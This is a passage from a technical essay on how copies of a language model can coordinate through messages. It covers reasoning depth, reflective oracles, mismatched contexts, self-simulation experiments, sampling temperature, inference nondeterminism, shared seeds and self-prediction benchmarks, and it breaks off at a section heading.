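A difference in depth matters more when the players always choose the best option. A sender would then always say "circle" for the blue circle, so L₁ is certain that "blue" means the blue square. A sender that expects this will use "blue" for the blue square, but a literal receiver will pick the wrong object half the time. If a correct choice earns 1 point and a mistake loses 4, the sender expects to gain 1 point but loses 1.5 on average. Conversely, a sender that expects a literal receiver will reject "blue" as too risky, even when the receiver is L₁ and would have understood it.

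Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, measured such effects in simulation. Each game had five images, and the sender could name the target's colour, shape or both. Sender S₁ planned for a literal receiver, and sender S₃ planned for L₂, a receiver that reasons about the sender. With messages from S₁, the literal receiver chose correctly in 85.5% of games and L₂ in 85.6%. With messages from S₃, the figures were 80.5% and 81.2%.

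How explicit the sender was therefore mattered more than whether the receiver had the depth the sender had planned for. In games of this size, S₁ used 1.24 words on average and S₃ used 1.09. The extra words helped partly because the receivers had learned the vocabulary imperfectly from examples. Copies have the same vocabulary, so they might benefit less from extra words.

In these games the ordinary meanings of the words limit how far extra reasoning can move the interpretation. An arbitrary code has no such anchor. Consider again the plan in which a model writes x for "faulty" but reads x as "leave". Suppose that at depth 0 each copy follows this plan, and that at every greater depth it responds in the best way to a partner one step shallower:

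| Depth | A's mark for a faulty file | B's reading of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | leave |
| 1 | o | repair |
| 2 | x | leave |
| 3 | o | repair |

Two copies that stop at the same depth always fail, because each has planned for a partner that stops one step earlier, but they succeed if their depths differ by one. If the original plan had been consistent, with x read as "repair", every combination of depths would have worked. The problem does not arise if B takes the marks at face value.

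### Consistent predictions and their uniqueness

The regress could also end in consistent predictions, with each agent correctly predicting an agent that is predicting it. Fallenstein and colleagues show that this is possible for idealised programs with access to a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program, which may also query the oracle, returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

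The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will return 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always return 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that there is an oracle that is consistent in this way for all such questions at once.

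The reflective oracle is not unique. They show that agents that use a reflective oracle to choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. If A chooses between the two sending rules for the list and B chooses between the two receiving rules, there are three equilibria. Two are the perfect codes. In the third, each copy picks one of its two rules at random with equal probability, and the average payoff is 1/2 per file. With the oracle for this third equilibrium, A predicts B's probabilities correctly, but the copies have no working code. Consistent predictions therefore don't determine which code the copies use, if any.

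*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called the Reflective Universal Inductor. The inductor averages the predictions of a very large class of programs and can give simpler programs more weight. These programs can query whether the inductor gives the next bit of a sequence a probability greater than p, so a program can describe a world that contains agents using the same inductor. Programs that run forever without producing an output contribute nothing to the average, whereas a reflective oracle may treat them as producing either answer.

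Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists for every suitable choice of initial weights, but they do not know whether each choice allows only one. If it does, the weights might favour one code over the other, perhaps because a simpler program describes it. If a choice allows several inductors, something else would have to select the one both agents use.

Both constructions are very different from a language model. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though we may never be able to tell that they have settled. Meulemans and colleagues say that their agents are also incomputable. These agents update their beliefs exactly, using their whole history, while a language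 model is adjusted gradually on batches of text and then computes each token in a fixed number of layers. Like the inductor, though, a language model can predict an agent's own actions along with what it observes.

The constructions also require all the agents to use the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* finds this assumption hard to justify, and Meulemans and colleagues describe its effect as "precomputed consistency". Copies of a model come closer to satisfying the assumption than most agents do, because they all use the same function π_θ. But an oracle's answers about the agents that use it are correct by definition, while ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a model's predictions about its copies are correct.

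Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, so the predictions may not match what the model does after training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports this effect in models trained to predict a measure of their own tendency to agree. A Gemma model's behaviour barely changed, and after one round of training its predictions nearly matched its new behaviour. A Llama model's behaviour changed more, and its predictions partly described how it had behaved before training.

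## When sender and receiver have different contexts

However A simulates B, it needs B's input to predict B's output. With the same weights, the same x can lead to "repair" after one set of project notes and to "leave" after another. To predict how B will read x, A therefore has to estimate what B's context contains and ignore anything that appears only in its own context.

### Averaging over possible contexts

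Suppose A has narrowed B's context down to three possibilities. The project's notes may include an old bug list with an x beside each fault, or a checklist with an x beside each finished file, or neither. Let P(cᵢ) be the probability that B has context cᵢ, and let r(cᵢ) be the chance that B reads the note correctly in that context. The overall chance of a correct reading is

q = Σᵢ P(cᵢ) · r(cᵢ).

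| B's context includes | Probability | Chance of a correct reading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bug list | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| neither | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| the checklist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.76. A sender that assumes the most probable context calculates 0.95 instead. It may have computed π_θ perfectly for that context, with the error coming entirely from the input. If a misreading loses four times what a correct reading gains, the code is worth using only when the probability of a correct reading is above 0.8 (the threshold L/(1 + L) from earlier). The sender therefore calculates an expected gain of 0.75 from the list but loses 0.2 on average.

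An unlikely context can cause a large share of the sender's error. B has the checklist only one time in ten, but that case accounts for 0.085 of the 0.19 by which the sender overestimates q.

### Losing context without changing the model

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separately measured how replacing an instance and replacing its context affect performance. The experiment used 56 small text games with hidden rules, each scored from 0 to 5. In one condition, a single instance played a game eight times and kept its whole history. In the others, a fresh instance of the same model took over after each round, with either the full record of earlier rounds or a note of at most 300 characters.

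On the ten games where notes hurt GPT-6.1 Sol the most, a single instance that played throughout averaged 4.24 over the last four rounds. Fresh instances with the full record averaged 4.29, even though the record left out their predecessors' reasoning. Fresh instances given a note instead averaged 3.47 when its writer could consult the full record, and 1.65 when each writer had only the previous note and its own round. With GPT-6 Astra, fresh instances with the full record did slightly better than the single instance. So a copy can take over another's work without measurable loss if it also gets the other's context.

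Liu attributes most of the loss in the chains of notes to writers that had not yet worked out the rules and so could not pass them on, rather than to misreading. A writer can also leave out something it does know. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found this in *AppSci-Bench*, which tested how well language models build AI agents. An orchestrating agent wrote instructions for a coding subagent, which saw nothing else of the orchestrator's context. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had the name of the data field in which documents would arrive but never passed it on. In one of these, the subagent's code looked for the document under three other names and never found it.

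Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never made this mistake, while GPT-OSS-120B made it in 8 of the 18 builds that involved attached documents. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that weaker models lose track of details over a long task. The omission could also occur because a model treats everything in its own context as available to the reader. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

A complete message can still fail. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) reports that a receiving model may repeat an operation even when the handoff correctly records it as finished. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) therefore checks whether a message keeps the essential information, whether the sender included the relevant evidence, and whether the receiver used it correctly.

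### Setting aside what only the sender knows

A has the information that x means "faulty". To predict how B will interpret the mark, A has to work out how it would interpret the mark itself without that information. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested a closely related ability in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*.

They took 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, and wrote each one for two genders and four races. This gave 520 prompts, and those for the same decision differed only in race, gender and the grammar that depends on them. They also wrote a version of each decision that left out race and gender and used "they". The model's answer to that version is its blinded answer, the one it gives when it actually lacks the information. The two models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,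 a small open model, and GPT-4.1, both now well behind the best models.

Christian and Mazor measured each answer as the logarithm of the odds,

response = ln(P(yes) / P(no)),

in units called logits. They then took the average absolute distance between the response to the full prompt and the response to the blinded one:

| What the prompt asked for | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Just an answer (default) | 1.34 | 3.85 |
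| An answer that does not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An answer that ignores race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The answer it would have given without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| An answer to a redacted text, also in the context | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Both models were further from the blinded answer when the prompt asked for it directly than when the prompt asked for no adjustment. For Qwen, a distance of 1.34 changes the odds by a factor of about 4, and a distance of 5.46 by a factor of about 235.

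In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by default, but favoured female applicants when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicants' gender. The switch looks more like a correction for a suspected bias than a simulation of the blinded model.

The last row of the table matters most for A, because the model in that test had its copy's whole scenario in its context. The user first asked for a version of the scenario without race or gender, and the researchers filled in a correct one as the model's reply. The user then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to answer only the redacted text. Race and gender no longer had a statistically significant effect on the answers, but they were still far from the blinded answers. GPT-4.1 leaned too far towards yes and Qwen too far towards no. If A copies B's input into its own working and continues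 from there, the rest of A's context can shift the result in the same way.

A prediction can be off by many logits and still give the right answer, so these distances are not error rates. For example, if the blinded model favours yes by ten logits, a prediction that is nine logits off still comes out as yes. The wording of the question also changed from row to row, and for Qwen, so did the opening words that the researchers supplied for the answer. Part of the distance may therefore come from the wording rather than from a failure to set information aside.

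### Asking a fresh copy

Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a new instance and returns its reply. The tool's description described this instance as "the exact same model version as yourself". When asked to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time. When asked what they would have decided without knowing either, Qwen used it 8% of the time and GPT-4.1 35%. Without either request, they hardly used it.

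GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these calls, but between a fifth and a third of the calls revealed the gender through a pronoun. Sometimes a model sent the scenario without the question. Christian and Mazor conclude that the model implicitly assumed the copy could see the conversation. A would make the same mistake if it sent the list of x's and o's without a key because its own context already contained the meaning of the marks. Trying the message on a test copy doesn't help if the sender writes the test as though that copy could see the sender's context.

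To see how the models would use a good test, the researchers gave them the copy's answer to a correctly redacted prompt. Both models mostly adopted that answer, and their responses were closer to the blinded ones than their default responses had been. In a second experiment, the models judged 60 disputes and had to set aside which party was the user. Qwen accepted the copy's verdict 85% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%, and both did so more often when the verdict favoured the user. A sender can therefore get an accurate prediction from a copy and still not act on it.

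### From decisions about people to messages

Christian and Mazor's results show that telling a model to disregard part of its context need not produce the output it would give without that part, even when the instruction specifies exactly what to disregard. But their models were deciding on loans rather than reading notes, so the results don't show how often a sender would wrongly predict its copy's reading of a signal. A's task is harder in one respect, because it must first work out what B lacks. It is easier in others, because A only has to predict which of two readings B will favour and can reason in writing first, whereas these models had to answer in a word. Race and gender are also unusual topics, because developers train models not to discriminate, and mentioning either may trigger habits that a list of file names would not.

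Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tests a situation closer to communication and covers newer models. A model plays a character in a scene. Its input includes a remark that the character cannot hear, or cannot understand because it is in a foreign language, and indicates that limit. A companion then asks the character about the remark. Each scene has a twin with a different hidden fact. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang takes the rate at which replies mention their own scene's hidden fact and subtracts the rate at which they mention the twin's.

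Across eleven open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points for foreign speech and 72 for inaudible speech. Yet when asked separately, ten of the eleven correctly answered in at least 87% of scenes that the character could not understand the foreign speech. So a model can correctly estimate what someone else knows and still not use that estimate when it writes.

The leading proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below about one point in the main conditions, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below six. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points in one condition but only 3 when it reasoned for longer. These results make it doubtful that the failures of Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 carry over to the best current models. However, Zhang's task only requires a model to keep a fact out of its reply, while A must also predict how B will interpret the mark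 without that fact.

### When small differences matter

Zhang also found that whether a model respected the character's limits could depend on the layout of the input. Changing only the format of the scene data raised Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points, and changing only the character description raised Qwen3.8-27B from 9 to 68. When Zhang changed four features of the prompt together, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1.

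A sender may thus know every relevant fact in B's context and still mispredict how B will read a message because it has the format wrong. Other measurements also show that small changes to a prompt can have large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which changes to separators, capitalization and spacing altered models' scores, and in which paraphrases changed which model scored best. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They found less sensitivity in larger models, in models further trained on example answers, and when the prompt included worked examples.

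Most such studies record whether a model gets a task right, which is only indirect evidence of how it understood the prompt. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) interprets the effects as changes in the task that the model infers from the prompt. If that is right, two copies with slightly different instructions may disagree about what the note is asking for, as well as about what x means. (Whether a model can predict the effect of such an edit on itself is a separate question.)

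Removing the hidden content from the model's input, leaving only what the character could observe, worked best in Zhang's tests. It reduced the average across the open-weight models from 61 points to zero. Asking the model to list what the character could perceive and then answer from that list cut the figure by about two thirds in the first set of scenes. This worked only when the list contained no hidden content. These results suggest that A would do better to use a test instance that never receives A's context than to try to ignore that context.

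### Instructions that both copies receive

An operator can also make the two contexts more alike. Suppose the standing instructions of both copies say that subagents never receive checklists. A can then rule out the third context in the example, and the chance of a correct reading becomes

(0.57 + 0.18) / 0.9 ≈ 0.83,

which is above the threshold of 0.8.

Putting the key itself into both copies' instructions is more effective, because the rest of B's context then matters less. If both copies have the sentence "x marks a file that needs repair", B's chance of reading the list correctly might rise to 0.99, 0.98 and 0.9 in the three contexts. The average would then be about 0.98, and the true figure would be at least 0.9 even if A were completely wrong about which context B has.

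The instruction should also say that both copies receive it, as the shared statement described earlier does. Otherwise A's sum still has to include contexts without the key.

Srivastava and colleagues plan this kind of fix for the missing field name. They intend to give the coding subagent the interface specification as a file, so that it no longer depends on the orchestrator's paraphrase.

Theoretical work suggests that communication can take many more bits when the parties share their context imperfectly. *Communication with Contextual Uncertainty* (Ghazi, Komargodski and colleagues, 2015) models two parties who each hold part of the data, one of whom has to compute a function of both parts. The function is their context. The paper constructs cases where one bit is enough if both parties know the function exactly, but they need at least on the order of √n bits, where n is the length of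 the data, if they know it slightly imperfectly. When the two parts of the data are statistically independent, the uncertainty increases the number of bits only by a constant factor.

These are worst cases, and language models rarely need to send the shortest possible message. *The Power of Shared Randomness in Uncertain Communication* (2017) adds that methods for handling an imperfectly shared context often fail when two or more parts of it are imperfectly shared at once. This is a reason for copies to share both the key and the instructions for using it. A shared key helps less if B has a rule, unknown to A, to skip files someone has already marked.

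### Doubt about the receiver's version

A may also be unsure whether B has the same weights, since B may be another model, a newer version or a fine-tune (a model whose weights have changed through further training). The sum over contexts extends to cover this, with one term for each combination of version and context. Suppose A is certain of B's context and would expect 0.95 from a copy, but gives only a 0.9 chance that B is one. If any other model would read the list correctly half the time, the figure falls to

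0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905.

The loss is small when the alternatives are similar models, and an ordinary English sentence would reduce it further. *Handoff Debt* (2026) had coding agents resume interrupted tasks and found that success depended on both the successor model and the handoff it received.

Identical weights may not give identical outputs when the number format or hardware differs. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts and hardware, and always took the most probable token to remove random sampling. The outputs still differed between two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs also differed across types and numbers of processors and across batch sizes (how many requests the hardware handles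 together), and that using 32-bit numbers greatly reduced the differences.

Rounding differences of this size matter mainly when two tokens are almost equally probable. They are unlikely to reverse a reading that B would give 95% of the time, but they could decide between two readings that are almost equally likely. If B reasons at length before it acts, one changed token early on can also change the rest of its reasoning.

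## What random sampling does to prediction

Even if A knows B's context and computes B's reading rule correctly, A gets only the probability of each reading. B may read x as "repair" nine times in ten, but A can't be certain how B will read any one note. Some of this randomness doesn't harm communication, and an operator can remove much of the rest.

### How the software draws a token

A forward pass gives every token in the vocabulary a score. With zᵢ for the score of token i, the software converts the scores into probabilities by the softmax formula:

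p_T(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, a software setting. A temperature below 1 moves probability towards the tokens with the highest scores, and a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a simple way to draw a token. The software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range and picks the token whose segment contains it. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the number 0.85 selects the second.

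The weights determine the scores but not the temperature, so two copies have the same reading rule only if they also run at the same temperature. Suppose B chooses its reading with a single token and reads x as "repair" with probability 0.9 at temperature 1. That probability is about 0.99 at temperature 0.5 and 0.75 at temperature 2. If the code is worth using only when the probability is above 0.8, A should not use it when B runs at temperature 2.

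### Three places where chance enters

Chance affects the sender's wording, but B sees the result. Once the note exists, it makes no difference what else A might have written. (It would matter if A tested one draft and then generated the note afresh, because the new version could differ from the one it tested.)

Sampling also affects how B reads the note, and A writes without access to the result. A single draw may determine how B reads the whole list. If B begins by writing that x marks the files to repair, that sentence becomes part of its context, and B will probably treat all forty marks accordingly. The note then succeeds completely nine times in ten and fails completely otherwise. If forty separate instances each handled one file and sampled a reading independently, 36 files on average would get the right treatment, but all forty would do so only 1.5% of the time.

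Finally, the copies may each have to choose a code separately, for instance because B has no key and tries to work out which mark A would have used. In that case, A's and B's randomly sampled choices have to match.

### Guessing and matching

Suppose the model could mark a faulty file with an x, a tick or an asterisk, and that in a given context it chooses them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A chooses one, and B, in the same context, has to guess which. B does best by always guessing x, which is right 70% of the time. If B instead makes its own choice as A did, the two choices match with probability

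0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54.

So B does worse by imitating A perfectly than by always naming A's most likely choice. A has the same problem if it runs a single test instance to predict B, because the test is only one more draw from the same distribution. After many tests, A can predict the most common outcome, but it will still be wrong 30% of the time. Any test of how well a model predicts its own sampled outputs has to allow for this limit on accuracy.

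The temperature changes both figures:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Best single guess is right | Two independent draws match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | 52% | 39% |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 70% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 91% | 83% |
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 100% | 100% |

A can also use test runs to estimate how often B would misread a note, but a strict standard requires many runs. To establish with 95% confidence that B reads the note correctly more than 99% of the time, A would need 299 runs without a misreading.

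### When temperature zero gives full agreement

The softmax formula divides by the temperature, so it cannot use a temperature of zero. Software that accepts the setting usually just takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Two copies with the same context then produce the same text, provided that their arithmetic gives the same scores and they break ties in the same way. Hydari and Iqbal note that greedy decoding typically breaks a tie by taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary's numbering. Two copies would therefore make the same choice even between two codes with equal scores, whereas at any temperature above zero they would match only half the time.

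Temperature zero makes B's reading consistent but not necessarily correct. In the earlier example with three possible contexts, B read the note correctly with probability 0.95 if it had the bug list, 0.6 if it had neither document and 0.1 if it had the checklist. If B settles its reading in a single token, temperature zero changes these probabilities to 1, 1 and 0. The overall chance of a correct reading rises from 0.76 to 0.9, but B now misreads the note every time it has the checklist.

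Operators cannot always choose the temperature. Real Python, a website for programmers, reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message that the setting is unsupported. On OpenRouter, a service offering models from many companies, requests to Claude Opus 4.7 succeed but the temperature setting has no effect. An operator there could believe that two copies are running at temperature zero when both are sampling.

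### Why identical requests get different answers

Even at temperature zero, the same request often produces different text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

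The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The operations in a language model's normal forward pass give exactly the same result when repeated on exactly the same inputs. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the common explanation that the differences arise because a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers in whatever order its parallel parts happen to finish.

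The company blames differences in batch size, which can change the order in which the software adds numbers. Batch size depends on how many requests the server is handling, which neither A nor B can see. A test instance and the real receiver may therefore get slightly different scores from the same weights and the same input.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving program SGLang adopted the method, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown there at about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a different method that generates text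 at normal speed, then checks it and redoes any part that fails the check. This method mainly slows the requests that need repeatable results.

These rewritten operations guarantee identical results only between GPUs of the same type. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a system that gives identical results across types. It also summarises the measurements in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which compared 12 hardware and batch-size settings. With 16-bit numbers, reasoning models' answers diverged within about the first 100 tokens on essentially every problem. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens.

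Counting different texts overstates the problem for A, because A only has to predict whether B will repair the files marked x. Many of the 80 answers about Feynman may differ only in wording. In the mathematics tests, nearly all the texts diverged but overall accuracy changed much less, although some answers may have gone from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, cancelling out in the total.

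### A seed that both copies know

The random numbers that select tokens usually come from an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies with the same context, settings and seed choose the same token if their arithmetic also agrees, because they compute the same probabilities and draw the same random number. Their contexts then remain identical, so the same holds for every later token. Two such copies choosing between the x, the tick and the asterisk at temperature 1 would match every time instead of 54% of the time, and neither would have to predict the other.

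Some companies let users set a seed. Cohere says consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but later updates to the model may change them. Rounding still causes some differences. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that over 98% of tokens matched when a second system used the same seed to check a model's output. The check used the same preceding text for each comparison, so one mismatch could not affect the next. When two copies generate text separately, a single mismatch can lead to different tokens afterward. If 98% of tokens matched and mismatches were independent, only about 13% of 100-token texts would match throughout.

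A shared seed also helps when the contexts differ slightly. Karvonen and colleagues explain that most current serving software draws a token by adding a random amount to each token's score and taking the highest total. With a shared seed, both copies add the same amounts, so the same token often wins even if their scores are not quite the same. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, prove that two parties using this method choose the same option with probability at least

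(1 − D) / (1 + D),

where D is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one party's distribution into the other's. Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues (2016), in *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling*, report a proof that no method can guarantee more for a given D unless the parties communicate.

Suppose A's context gives the three marks probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and B's gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so D is 0.1. Independent draws match 49% of the time. With a shared seed, the formula gives a lower bound of 82%, and an exact calculation by the method of Daliri and colleagues gives 89%. No method could exceed 90% for these two distributions.

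A shared random seed helps the copies match only if they are choosing from the same options. If A chooses a mark for "faulty" while B chooses a meaning for x, sharing random numbers does not make the mark and the meaning more likely to match. A model that writes x for "faulty" and reads x as "leave" would still fail with a shared seed. The operator could avoid this by first asking both copies the same question, such as which of two codes to use, and having each write down its answer. The copies also have to be at the same point in the random sequence, which they may not be if B has already written more text than A.

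If A can start a test instance with B's context, the note and the same seed, the test should show the reading B will give, unless rounding differences change it. If A only sees the seed in its own context, it would still have to work out the random numbers and B's probabilities to predict that reading. An operator who can arrange the test could also put a key in both contexts, which is simpler and works even if the rest of the contexts differ.

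### Whether a model can tell its own temperature

To estimate B's reliability from its own, a sender needs some idea of the temperature they both run at. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could report their own temperature. Comşa and Shanahan had earlier described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then seemed to judge correctly from it whether its temperature was high or low.

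Song and colleagues asked four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or no particular style. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, then asked each model whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature was.

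In a second study, all four models judged each sentence written at a temperature of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, based on the sentence and a description of the request. Models' reports on their own sentences were no more accurate than other models' judgements, and neither did better than chance.

The four models are now old, but newer ones may have the same difficulty. The software applies the temperature after the forward pass produces its scores, so the setting can affect the model's later processing only through the tokens drawn, and a short sentence contains few tokens. With a longer text, a model might in principle have an advantage over others because its own weights determine how improbable each token was, but the experiment did not test this. An operator can avoid the problem by stating the temperature in A's context.

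### Noise and systematic error

Repetition reduces the effect of sampling. Suppose an operator gives the note to three copies in B's situation, each of which reads it correctly with probability 0.8, and follows the majority. The majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

With five copies the figure is about 0.94. The calculation assumes independent draws. If all the copies run at temperature zero or share a seed, they give the same reading, so a vote adds nothing.

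A vote makes the most probable reading more likely to win, whether or not A intended it. If each copy reads the note correctly with probability 0.2, a majority of three is right only 10.4% of the time.

A's prediction can also be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with chance. Let f be the probability that A gives for a correct reading and q the true probability. If a correct reading counts as 1 and a misreading as 0, the average squared error of A's forecast is

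(f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) comes from sampling and would remain even if f equaled q. The term (f − q)² comes from A's mistake about the reading rule. If f is 0.9 and q is 0.8, sampling contributes 0.16 to the error and the mistake adds 0.01. If q is 0.2 instead, sampling still contributes 0.16, but the mistake adds 0.49.

Asking A for its forecast again does not correct such a mistake, because A will probably repeat it. The models that called their temperature high after every crazy sentence would be just as wrong on average across another hundred crazy sentences. A can discover the error only from evidence about the reading rule. For example, it could run copies in B's context and count how often they read the note as A intended.

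## How well language models predict their own outputs

If A cannot run copies of itself in B's context, it has to predict how B will read a message from what it can tell about its own behaviour. Researchers test this self-prediction by asking a model what it would output if given a certain prompt. They then give that prompt to a fresh instance of the model and compare the prediction with the actual output.

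Such tests can show how often the forecasts are right and whether a model forecasts its own outputs better than an outsider with the same evidence. A model that does better has privileged access, meaning information about itself that the outsider lacks. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the question is whether a model's report depends on internal states that outside observers cannot reach or on general inference from evidence open to everyone.

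A model can predict its own outputs accurately without privileged access. Almost any model could predict that another will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. A model with privileged access can still be wrong most of the time, if outsiders are wrong even more often. When A writes its note, only the accuracy of its predictions matters, whatever the source of that accuracy. But A's accuracy counts as evidence that sharing weights helps only if an outsider would have done worse.

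### Associations, refusals and difficulty

Early work measured hypothetical consistency, which is whether a model's answer to "what would you say to this prompt?" matches what it says when given the prompt. Binder and colleagues cite a study by Chen and others, first released in 2023, which found that models often fail this test.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (August 2025) tested 15 models on three kinds of forecast. In the association test, each model listed five words it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it saw the target again with candidate words and had to say which ones had been on its list. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, classified 63% of the candidates correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

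Even 63% may overstate how well the models predict their own outputs. Most candidates were not on the list, so always answering "no" would have scored above 50%, but most of the models said that far too many candidates would be on it. On the other hand, some of the errors may come from sampling rather than poor self-knowledge. A list has room for only five words, and if the model samples it at random, a second list might differ from the first.

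In the refusal test, the models saw about 1,000 questions, some on crime and other dangerous topics, and predicted whether they would answer each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering. An outsider who knew about this tendency could correct for it. Reversing all of Gemini's predictions would have made them right 68% of the time, or somewhat less if some of its errors were answers in the wrong format.

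The third test asked each model to rank four exam questions by how hard it would find them. Difficulty was measured first by whether the model answered correctly and then by how many tokens it used. The larger models put about 70% of the pairs in the right order and the smaller ones about 60%. Four models that reason in writing before they answer averaged 68.3%, and four comparable models without reasoning averaged 68.7%, although the reasoning models did better on the exam questions themselves (88.2% against 80.1%). This comparison covers only the difficulty test, and the best model on the other two tests, o4-mini, is a reasoning model.

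### The next few words and a later decision

The benchmark that Naphade and colleagues published in March 2026 tests more specific forecasts. In one task, a model has to name the kth word of its reply to a prompt, with k between 1 and 10, without writing out any reasoning. Scores for ten models ranged from 38% for Hermes 4 405B to 60% for Llama 3.3 70B, far above chance, which is near zero. But replies often open with conventional phrases, and a forecaster could name some of those words without knowing anything particular about the model.

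The same ten models took the ethical-dilemma test described earlier, in which a model predicts the choice it will make after reasoning. They scored between 54% and 70%.

A further task works backwards. The model sees one of its own responses and five wordings of a question, and has to pick the wording that produced the response. The ten models were right between 36% and 61% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. This resembles B's side of the problem, since B sees a message and may have to infer what led A to write it. (The benchmark's remaining task, in which one instance gives clues and another guesses a word, tests communication directly.)

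Naphade and colleagues also show how a model could answer such questions without simulating anything. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 prompts to make the first or second word of its reply one of 50 randomly assigned labels. They then asked the model what that word would be, a question that never appeared in training, and found that it had become better at naming the right label. Since the question contained the prompt, the association between prompt and label may have been enough to produce the answer.

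Models can also report broader tendencies acquired in training. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to behave in particular ways, such as taking risks, and the models could then describe those tendencies when asked. With this kind of knowledge, A might be able to take the shortcut mentioned earlier and recall how its model usually marks errors.

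### Whether an edit would change the answer

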